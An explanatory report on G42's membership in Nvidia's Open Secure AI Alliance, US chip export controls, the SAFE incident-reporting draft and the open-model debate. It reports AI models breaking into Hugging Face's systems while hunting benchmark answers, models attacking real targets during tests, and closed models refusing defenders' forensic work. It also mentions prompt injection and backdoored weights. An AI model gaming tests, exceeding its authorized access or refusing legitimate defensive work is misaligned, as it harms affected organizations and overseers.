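# G42 in the Open Secure AI Alliance and the UAE's effort to be trusted with US AI technology

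## Who G42 is and what it announced in July 2026

On July 27, 2026, the Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence company G42 announced that it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that builds open tools for cyber defense. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had just formed the alliance. G42 runs data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), rents out computing power and builds AI systems for governments and companies. It depends on American chips for nearly all of this work, and it can buy them only with US government approval.

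Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, explained the decision in a post on X that The National quoted. He wrote that the future of AI depends on both how capable models become and how securely countries and companies can build on them. He called the most advanced open models, which anyone may download, "an essential part of that future, alongside frontier closed models", which users can reach only through the maker's service. He also wanted "security, trust and sovereign control" designed in from the start.

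The subheading of Combs (2026), *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, leaves out the half of that sentence about closed models and quotes Xiao as saying only that "Frontier open models are essential". G42 isn't a partisan of open models, though the subheading makes it sound like one. Its partners include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose models are mostly closed. In November 2026 the Abu Dhabi energy company ADNOC signed an agreement with OpenAI and G42, according to Gnana (2026), *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*.

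"Sovereign control" means the power of a state or company to decide where its AI systems run, who may use them and under which law. Xiao's wording is close to Nvidia's own. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement, argues that defenders need both open and closed models, so that sovereign control is available where security requires it. But G42 had already been selling sovereignty as a product for some time. In January 2026 it introduced "Digital Embassies", an offer to other governments based on the idea that sovereignty is a "legal and operational status" that can hold even when the computers are in several places.

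The announcement also put G42 on one side of a US debate over whether to restrict open AI models. The Friday before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted open models in his first post on X and attached a letter of support from 25 large companies. The National reported rumors that US regulators might try to ban some of these models. In the founding statement, Nvidia asks policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions.

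The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, is the main source for what G42 said that day. In the 2010s the paper passed from a state-owned publisher to International Media Investments, a company of Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is a brother of G42's chairman. That connection is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Nvidia does confirm that G42 joined, naming it among the alliance's "inaugural partners". The size of the group is less clear. The National counted at least 37 other companies at the launch, while Nvidia's list has since grown to about 120 names.

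### The company

G42, formally Group 42 Holding Ltd, was founded in 2018. It began under the Royal Group, a business of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and most of its funding has come from inside the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. By 2021 it was already working in energy, health care and finance, according to a press release from Silver Lake (2021), an American private equity firm that had just invested in it. It had also helped Abu Dhabi's health department with diagnostics and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic.

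G42 is now a holding company that operates mostly through subsidiaries. A profile from Mercedes-AMG F1, the motor racing team, lists several of them: Khazna builds and runs data centers, CPX sells physical and cyber security, Analog works on edge computing (processing data close to where devices collect it), and Inception develops AI models. Inception has since changed its name to Inception42. Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes the change as a move away from research and towards deploying AI agents in heavily regulated settings. Through CPX, G42 has a commercial interest in cyber defense, apart from any other reasons it had for joining the alliance.

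Core42, G42's cloud business, is the subsidiary that matters most for the question of chips. G42 created it in October 2023 by merging three of its companies, G42 Cloud, Injazat and Inception, though Inception later became separate again. Core42 rents out computing power and AI services. In May 2026 Core42 (2026), describing itself as a specialist in "sovereign cloud and AI infrastructure", announced a partnership to serve Abu Dhabi government entities and the companies of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Mubadala is also a G42 shareholder, so the company's owners and customers partly overlap.

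G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Fortune (2024) also calls him the controlling shareholder. Because he leads both G42 and the UAE's security establishment, an American official deciding whether to trust G42 to keep its word is, in large part, deciding whether to trust that establishment.

Xiao gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the study after its researchers visited the UAE in late 2024.

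Three outside investors stand beside Sheikh Tahnoon:

- Mubadala took a minority stake in 2020. It paid with companies: Injazat and Khazna passed to G42 as part of the deal, as Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, reported.
- Silver Lake invested in April 2021. The two firms kept the terms private, but Middle East AI News puts the sum at $800 million.
- Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, the subject of Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

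All three investors have a senior executive on G42's board. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the board's meeting at the end of 2025 names Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban, and Microsoft's president Brad Smith. Jassem Al Zaabi, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department, is also on the board. The size of each investor's stake is unclear because G42 rarely publishes figures about its shares.

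G42's ownership may also change soon, though nobody has announced a deal. In mid-July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, a story relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling Americans a majority stake. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which summarizes the Bloomberg story, a G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions.

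### Open models, closed models and agents

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its makers set through training. Whether a model is open or closed depends on who may have those numbers.

The maker of a closed model keeps its weights private. A user sends a question over the internet to the maker's computers and gets an answer back, as with ChatGPT. The maker can refuse a request, change the model or cut the user off.

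Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and adapt them, though the training data and methods may stay private. Nvidia's example is GLM 5.2. Earlier in 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. By Nvidia's account, the closed AI tools Hugging Face tried could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked parts of the investigation. So Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, used it to analyze more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

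With an open-source model, the developer also discloses the software and the development process, so that other people can reproduce the model as well as run it. In practice, companies use the term loosely. Nvidia writes that SpaceXAI has "open sourced" Grok Build, an AI program for writing code, and that SpaceXAI plans to "open source the weights" of its Grok models. Publishing a program's code is open source in the usual sense, but a model whose weights alone are public is an open-weight model.

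Customers can use open-weight models without running them themselves, through a Core42 service called the Compass API. A company that does this sends its requests to Core42's computers, much as it would send them to OpenAI's, and depends on Core42 for as long as it does so. The difference is that the company could leave, download the same model and run it on its own computers.

An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by running code or using other programs. An agent can fix a fault in a program by opening the file, changing the code and running the tests itself, whereas a chatbot only tells the programmer how to fix it. *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, divides an agent into three parts: the model, the "harness" through which it observes its surroundings and acts, and the guardrails that limit what it may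 do. Microsoft's MDASH, one of the projects that Nvidia lists, uses several agents to find bugs in software, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Both attackers and defenders could use such a tool, which is why the alliance puts so much weight on the controls around the model.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

Training and running advanced models takes huge numbers of chips. CSIS gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which reportedly raised $6 billion in November 2024 to buy 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for a single supercomputer. American companies design the best of these chips, so the US government has a say over who else can build at that scale.

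It uses that power mainly against China, because officials and lawmakers in Washington fear that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military and help Chinese companies catch up in AI. The controls are also a bargaining tool. According to CSIS, the Biden administration reasoned that countries that want American chips badly enough will accept conditions, such as tighter security or fewer Chinese suppliers, and that this gives the United States influence over them. The UAE is a natural place to try this because it has money and energy to spare and close ties with both the United States and China. The campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with American partners will cover ten square miles and offer five gigawatts of data center capacity, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. It is the largest American-backed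 deployment outside the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. A company that wants to ship controlled chips abroad normally applies to BIS for a license, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. In November 2025, for example, the United States cleared G42 to receive 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class systems, according to TNW. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy advanced chips without a license for each export, but this arrangement lasts only until about April 2027.

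The rules are meant to prevent diversion, which is the passing of controlled chips, or of computing done on them, to a party that US rules bar. In the simplest case, a trading firm buys servers, declares that they will stay in its own data center, and then ships them to a barred buyer in China. Diversion is harder to detect when nothing is shipped. As CSIS points out, people can use AI chips remotely, so a barred company could rent time on a cluster in Abu Dhabi through a front company, and a physical inspection would still find every chip in its rack.

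TNW reports that US officials have worried about a gap in the rules that let Chinese firms buy advanced Nvidia servers through subsidiaries abroad. Such a purchase is diversion if the rules bar the subsidiary as well as its parent. If they bar only the parent, the sale is lawful, but a Chinese firm still gets servers that the controls are meant to keep from it.

The remote case is the pressing one for G42 because Core42 sells access to its computers. The US government therefore has to trust G42 itself, its judgment about its customers, and its ability to notice when one of them is lying.

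### Dates, 2024 to 2026

- April 16, 2024: Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42.
- May 22, 2025: G42 and partners including OpenAI and Nvidia launch Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.
- November 20, 2025: G42 announces US approval for exports of advanced chips to it.
- February 2026: G42 publishes a plan for tracking the use of its US chips.
- July 10, 2026: The United States lets G42 buy advanced chips without a license for each export.
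- July 27, 2026: G42 announces that it is joining the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- September 2026: Bloomberg reports exploratory talks about an American majority owner for G42.
- November 2, 2026: ADNOC signs an agreement with OpenAI and G42.

### What could joining show?

G42 needs American permission to buy chips. Seventeen days after getting it, and about nine months before it expires, the company joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a security group led by its American chip supplier, Nvidia. It is natural to connect the two events. UAE Preferred's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Joins Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI Alliance*, a page on a promotional website, does so by presenting the membership as "the next layer" of a partnership with the United States that already includes investment and access to computing power.

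That reading may be too quick, because Nvidia's founding statement covers software, agents and open models but not chips or export rules. BIS wants to know where the chips are and who is using them. G42 could be sincere about open security tools and still rent a cluster to the wrong customer, or it could keep perfect records of every chip without joining an alliance. Membership is evidence of trustworthiness only if something connects it to how G42 handles its chips, and the first place to look for that connection is in what the alliance asks of its members.

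## What membership in the Open Secure AI Alliance means

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a voluntary group of companies and foundations that share open tools for securing AI agents. Its members are also drafting guidelines for reporting incidents, and they publicly oppose broad restrictions on open models. The alliance isn't a regulator and doesn't certify anyone. Nothing it has published requires members to contribute tools or open their systems to inspection.

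Nvidia launched the alliance six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported that the Trump administration was considering limits on some open-weight models. The Stack's account of the background to the launch also includes the release of Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that came close to the best closed models. So from the start, the group has aimed both to build better security tools and to persuade Washington that open models help defenders.

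The security work builds on the Akrites initiative and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two earlier efforts at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. The members plan to use open technology to fix and disclose vulnerabilities, software faults that attackers can exploit.

### Tools for the parts of an agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle complaints by reading customers' emails, looking up their accounts and paying small refunds. In the alliance's view, the agent's safety depends so much on the software around the model that choosing a good model isn't enough. Most of the members' tools are for that software.

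When the bank's computers receive a request for an account record, they first need to verify that it came from the complaints agent and not from a program impersonating it. According to NVIDIA, the American server maker HPE contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a set of standards and methods for giving each program an identity that other programs can check cryptographically.

Once the bank can identify an agent, it still needs to control what the agent may do. Amazon contributes Cedar, a language for writing permissions, which appears in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* along with most of the other tools here. The bank could write a rule that lets the complaints agent refund up to $50. Unlike a language model, Cedar is deterministic, so the same request gets the same answer every time. The rule would block a $5,000 refund even if a customer persuaded the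 agent to promise one.

For the harness, Nvidia contributes NOOA, a research framework that helps developers test and trace what an agent does. Guardrails add a check on content, such as Shieldstral, an open-weight model released by the French AI developer Mistral that classifies material as safe or unsafe. Classifiers make mistakes, so the bank would be unwise to rely on one instead of the refund limit.

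When something does go wrong, the bank needs logs. Uber has published key parts of ADR, a system that reconstructs what an agent did from the first prompt to the outcome. Uber's own version handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. With such a tool, an investigator could trace a bad refund back through the agent's steps, perhaps to a hidden instruction in a customer's email. The bank then has to recover, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, is adding features that let an interrupted agent resume from a saved state instead of starting again.

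Gene Moody, field chief technology officer at the security company Action1, doubts that tools like these will have the effect the alliance hopes for. He told Muncaster that thousands of open models already exist, and that anyone who runs one on their own hardware can modify or remove its safety controls. The tools therefore can't control agents that other people run, including an attacker's, but they can still protect a defender's own systems. The bank's refund limit, for example, sits on the bank's side and works even if the program requesting money has no guardrails left.

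Nvidia's two posts count many kinds of work as a "contribution." Some members handed over new code, but Hugging Face's contribution at the launch was Safetensors, a safe file format for model weights that it had offered to a different body, the PyTorch Foundation. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, contributes insights from its own reports, and CrowdStrike's contribution includes a model that writes queries for one of its products. Much of the alliance's "open defense stack" is a catalog of work that members were doing anyway. This doesn't make the tools less useful, but it means a company could get into the catalog without doing much for the alliance.

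The Open Secure AI Alliance puts all this software on top of a "trusted foundation" that includes hardware identity, isolation and protected keys. This is the closest the group comes to the question of chips, but the foundation's purpose is to give the agent software a secure base.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting and learning from AI security incidents. On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation published a draft as a "request for comments", which anyone may criticize or suggest changes to. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

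When someone finds an ordinary software fault, they publish a description, the maker issues a fix, and users install it. Agents often fail in ways that don't fit this process. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached. The fault lies in how the agent behaved, and it may not behave the same way next time.

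Under the draft, a case would go roughly like this:

1. An agent does something reportable. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main kinds: it gets into another organization's system without authorization, it breaches confidential information, or it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Some near misses count too.
2. The company responsible saves the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions and the permissions and credentials it had.
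3. It warns the organizations affected as soon as possible. Where there has been a credible exposure of data, customers should hear within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
4. Within four business days it sends a first, confidential report to SAFE.
5. SAFE compares the case with others, looks for failures that keep recurring and recommends controls against them.
6. Within 30 days, where security and the law allow, the company publishes a preliminary account of the facts. Within 90 days it gives an update on repairs.

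Under the draft, a company would have to report an agent that broke into a real system even if everyone involved thought the system was a simulation, because "[i]ntent does not determine whether an event is reportable". On July 31, Anthropic disclosed recent cases in which three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft's possible remedies for unintended access to real systems include blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default, giving it a list of permitted targets and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain.

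Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the model for SAFE is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses in aviation. NASA receives the reports and removes the reporter's identity, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), punishes violations. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days. TinyFish (2026), a technology company that compared the two systems in August, found that the SAFE draft had no independent recipient and no formal protection for companies that disclose, and that removing identities was so far only a design principle.

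The missing protection could matter a lot. Pilots get some protection when they report honest mistakes, but a company that reports to SAFE gets no immunity, and its report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it. The problem is worst for near misses, which Krell expects to be the most valuable reports. They are also the easiest to keep quiet about, because nobody outside the company knows about them. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be so, but Nvidia helped write the draft, and it is easier for a company to support the proposal than to report its own failures under it.

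The draft invites governments to take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a system for learning rather than for blame or enforcement, governed independently so that no single company controls its findings. So although Axios reports that participants would have to disclose certain incidents, it is unclear what would happen to one that didn't.

SAFE is still a draft. In late 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page still presented it as a request for comments, with no finished text and no list of companies that had agreed to take part.

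### How SAFE would apply to G42

SAFE could matter to G42 because the proposed membership includes cloud and hosting providers. If a SAFE member ran an agent on computers belonging to Core42, G42's cloud business, and the agent broke into a hospital's records, the member would have to report the incident. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, reviewers would then ask, among other things, whether a cloud provider had undermined a control the customer relied on. Core42 might, for example, have left open a network connection that the customer believed was closed. The inquiry would provide information about how well Core42 runs its cloud.

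Suppose a front company rents a Core42 cluster for a barred Chinese developer, a case of remote diversion. No AI system has broken into anything, no confidential data has leaked, and every control on every agent has worked. The event doesn't fit any of the main kinds of incident in the draft, so Core42 could follow SAFE exactly and have nothing to report. US export officials would learn very little about diversion from SAFE, even once it is finished and with G42 as a member.

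### What a member has to do

On its home page, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites companies, researchers and governments to join. Members may contribute tools, models or research, work with bodies such as OpenSSF on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. The page gives no minimum contribution or deadline for contributing.

It also links to no charter and lists no fees, voting rights, audits or grounds for expulsion. Some of these may exist privately, since new members sign up through the Linux Foundation's enrollment system and may accept terms there. But outsiders have no public text showing what G42 promised by joining. SAFE would impose real duties, but the draft assigns them to SAFE's members, a proposed group broader than the alliance. A company could apparently belong to the alliance and stay out of SAFE.

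The Cloud Security Alliance, a separate industry body, has criticized the group for lacking a charter. A charter normally sets out who makes decisions, what members owe and how the others can remove a member. Without one, membership has no fixed meaning, and a company that behaves badly has no membership terms to breach.

Other groups at the Linux Foundation show what such rules look like. OpenSSF's charter puts a governing board in charge and opens the technical work to anyone, member or not. The Agentic AI Foundation, which also works on agents, publishes its membership fees. Its top level is limited to eight companies and costs $350,000 for Linux Foundation members and $370,000 for others. Associate members have no vote. A published list of fees and votes lets an outsider work out what a member has paid for and what it can influence, though paying a fee doesn't prove that a company is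 trustworthy.

On September 2, 2026, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Both gave neutrality as the reason, since many members compete with one another and some might hesitate to give code or incident reports to a group that Nvidia runs. The Foundation had been a partner since the launch, and Virtualization & Cloud Review points out that the move formalized a role the Foundation already partly played. The Foundation now also runs enrollment and the website. G42 buys its most important chips from Nvidia, so its membership looks a little less like a favor to a supplier now that the project is neutral.

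The move doesn't seem to have added any duties for members, though. "Neutral governance" is about which company controls the alliance's work. It doesn't mean the Linux Foundation has looked into members' conduct.

### Who has joined, and when G42 did

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published the day the alliance launched, lists 37 members, including Nvidia and the Foundation itself but not G42. Open Source For You, which reported that G42 had joined, also gave a total of at least 37, but one of its examples, Perplexity, isn't on the Foundation's list either. The roster was evidently changing within hours or days. By August 4, Nvidia counted more than 120 members.

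The title "inaugural partner", which NVIDIA gives G42 in its revised launch post, doesn't mean much. The same post gives it to Amazon, which joined on August 4, according to an NVIDIA post from that day. Most likely, G42 signed up at or just after the launch, too late for the first list, and NVIDIA later gave the title to everyone who joined in the first weeks. G42 is an early member, but there is no sign that it helped found the group.

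OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the most important AI developers, hadn't joined as of early August, and The Stack reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent. It attributed Anthropic's absence to the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons and wanted mandatory safety tests for all AI models. At the launch, Muncaster could find no clear reason why any of the three hadn't joined.

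Their absence especially weakens SAFE, because the incidents that prompted it involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If neither company takes part, the exchange will miss reports from developers whose agents have already caused serious trouble. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers needed to be involved and that the industry needed agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope.

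OpenAI, one of G42's closest American partners, stayed out of the alliance, so staying out can't be a sign that an AI company is unfit to work with Americans. It would be odd, then, to treat G42's membership as strong evidence that it is fit to work with them.

### What G42 has contributed

G42 has no publicly known contribution to the alliance. Nvidia's launch post and its August 4 post together describe work by 23 companies, and G42 isn't among them. It also isn't among the five companies that the Linux Foundation names as drafters of SAFE. Peng Xiao offers no tool, model or staff in his statement on joining, as quoted by The National (2026). HPE (2026) was more specific when it joined, naming the open-weight models, agent harnesses and identity frameworks it was already using to secure its software.

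Roughly a hundred other members are in the same position as G42. Nvidia presented its August list as a selection of recent work and promised more, so G42 may have done something that Nvidia left out. G42 could also contribute through CPX and Inception42. But when the Linux Foundation welcomed the alliance in July, it praised companies for contributing working code, "and not just thoughts about the need for safety", and G42 is not yet known to have contributed any.

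The alliance's known tools so far come from other companies, most of them American, and G42 has had no visible part in building them. The promotional site UAE Preferred nevertheless presents Abu Dhabi as one of the places where people are designing the world's AI security. That could become true later.

### Membership, certification and standards

G42's place on the alliance's member list shows only that G42 wanted to join and that nobody turned it away. The alliance has announced no assessment like the one behind a certificate, in which an assessor compares a company with an existing written standard and finds that it passes. A company can fail that assessment, and the assessor can withdraw the certificate later.

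The members of a standards body, by contrast, agree on a common text, such as a file format or a set of rules for proving identity, and anyone can then check whether a product follows it. The alliance may move in this direction, since its members want to work on shared standards and SAFE could one day publish tests and reference configurations. Even then, helping to write a standard would not show that a member meets it, since a company can sit on a standards committee and still ship products that fail the standard. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, is sceptical about new AI security initiatives in general. He told Muncaster that in many cases their members are trying to set industry standards before governments pass laws.

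The alliance is also separate from the older, similarly named Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI works on how to build and run AI systems securely, including how to prevent model theft and the poisoning of training data. It has a governing board and a technical steering committee, according to AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not joined the alliance, were all founding sponsors of CoSAI, so they don't object to joining security coalitions in general. Eight current alliance members, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, were also founding sponsors, so a company can belong to both.

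### What would change if G42 left

If G42 left the alliance, Core42's customers would keep the same contracts and their data would stay on the same computers. G42 could keep using Cedar, NOOA and the other open-source tools, because their licenses don't depend on membership. It could still comment on the SAFE draft, and it would have no alliance certificate to lose. Its American chips would remain under its own compliance framework, in which the alliance has no role. G42 says it runs that framework under guidelines from the US Commerce Department.

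If G42 left the alliance, it would lose its place on the list and perhaps some influence over what the alliance tells policymakers. It would also have to explain itself, since leaving a security group looks worse than never having joined. G42 therefore has a mild reason to stay but little reason to do anything as a member.

Leaving the alliance would matter more if SAFE were in force and G42 had signed up to it. Leaving would then end G42's promise to warn customers of a data exposure within 72 hours and to report its failures to people outside the company. A bank or ministry choosing a cloud provider could reasonably care about those commitments, and could learn something from G42's membership that it couldn't learn from a press release. So far, G42's only visible contribution to the alliance has been to add its name to the case for open models.

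## Open models and sovereign control

G42 has joined others in arguing that defenders need AI tools they can inspect and run themselves, because closed services can refuse to help them in an emergency. They acknowledge that open models carry real risks, but say closed models do too, and conclude that governments shouldn't restrict open models broadly.

The argument matters to G42 because the company sells AI to governments that want sovereign control over it. Those governments will care who can examine the model, who can refuse to run it and who can take it away.

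### The Hugging Face incident

The alliance's main evidence comes from July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions.

The closed models that Hugging Face's staff tried first refused to help, because their safety filters treated records of an attack much like a real one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. With its help, they worked out within hours, rather than the usual days, what the intruder did,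 which credentials it touched and which of its actions were decoys.

NVIDIA writes that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyze the actions "and contain the intrusion", which slightly overstates the model's role. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using the model for forensic analysis and presents closing the hole, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials as separate work. The disclosure also includes a caution that the alliance leaves out: "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

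### Inspecting and running a model

A programmer can read open-source code to find a fault, but a model's open weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the developer trained the model to misbehave on some rare signal. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised this problem in a letter to the commerce secretary, warning that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that auditing gives only limited assurance (Cotton, 2026). This is a serious objection to trusting a model on the grounds that the public can inspect it.

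The difficulty of understanding a model's weights is a weaker objection to the idea that defenders should run their own tools. Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 without understanding its weights, and running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials off other companies' computers. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. A bank that tests one in March is still running the tested model in June, whereas the maker of a closed model can alter it at any time. Open weights therefore allow a weaker form of inspection, in which users can test an unchanging model as much as they want.

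Cost is a more practical difficulty. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and a small hospital is unlikely to own the machines to run it. Readers who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about how much hardware a smaller company would need. A company without enough hardware would have to rent it, perhaps from Core42, and would then depend on that provider in an emergency.

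### Refusal in an emergency

Hugging Face's experience shows that closed services can refuse a defender, but the providers could fix much of this by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face says it shared its feedback with the providers. If they act on it, the incident may later look like a case of badly tuned filters.

A government order is harder to fix. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight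 Models*). Fable was evidently back by mid-July, since it was among the models that turned Hugging Face away. The Next Web calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

For a customer in Abu Dhabi, the June order is better evidence for the alliance's argument than the Hugging Face incident. A model already on the customer's own machines would have kept running, while no contract with Anthropic or change to its filters would have kept Fable 5 available.

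### Whether closed models are as risky

NVIDIA concedes that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but says such risks "are not unique to open systems". The July incident supports this, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes the same point against Anthropic, the most prominent critic of the pro-open campaign.

But a risk found in both kinds of model can still be larger in one. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argues that open-weight models may be more dangerous because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. In a joint report that supports the point about guardrails, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that a user could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest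 model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The alliance answers that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. This is fairly convincing for software, because a tool that finds a vulnerability also helps the owner fix it. But the argument doesn't apply to biology, so it doesn't by itself justify releasing every model.

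Much of this disagreement is about the ability to withdraw a model after its release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but nobody can withdraw GLM 5.2, however dangerous it turns out to be. A ministry in Abu Dhabi has reason to see Anthropic's control as a threat, while an official who fears a catastrophic attack has reason to see it as a safeguard.

Both camps also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) points out that Nvidia gains when open models spread because more companies then need hardware to run them.

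### Huang's letter and the appeal to policymakers

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Jensen Huang shared on July 24, makes a broader case than the alliance does. It says open weights can lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It also acknowledges more than the alliance's statement does, saying that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

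Microsoft shepherded the open-weights letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), though people often treat it as Huang's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which do, signed later. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2. Google and OpenAI have supported open weights in public but stayed out of the alliance.

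The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. On security, the alliance similarly asks governments to treat open models and tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", to invest in shared datasets and attack simulators, and to avoid "blanket restrictions".

Hardly any of the main participants want a blanket restriction, though. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks barring American businesses from using them would do little to prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He favors mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Cotton wants to bar government contractors from using Chinese models and to build up American open models as a replacement. The alliance could support either proposal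 without contradicting its own conclusion.

The alliance has a reason to worry about narrower rules. If a closed model fails a mandatory test, its developer can still release it to a few vetted users and monitor what they do. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit access this way, because one published or leaked copy can be shared with everyone. A test that applies equally to both kinds could therefore restrict open models much more in practice. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether that is unfair or simply reflects the greater risk of open models.

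### Where the US debate stands in late 2026

By mid-October 2026, the United States had not broadly banned open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The debate has partly moved from whether a model is open to which country it comes from.

Recent US policy has favored American open models. In August the White House completed a framework under which developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing before release. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), it applies to closed US models with advanced hacking abilities and exempts open models made by US companies. But the administration still hadn't published the framework more than two months later, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the open questions. In September,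 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

Chinese models face a growing set of restrictions on government use:

- The defense act for 2026, already law, restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarizes the provision.
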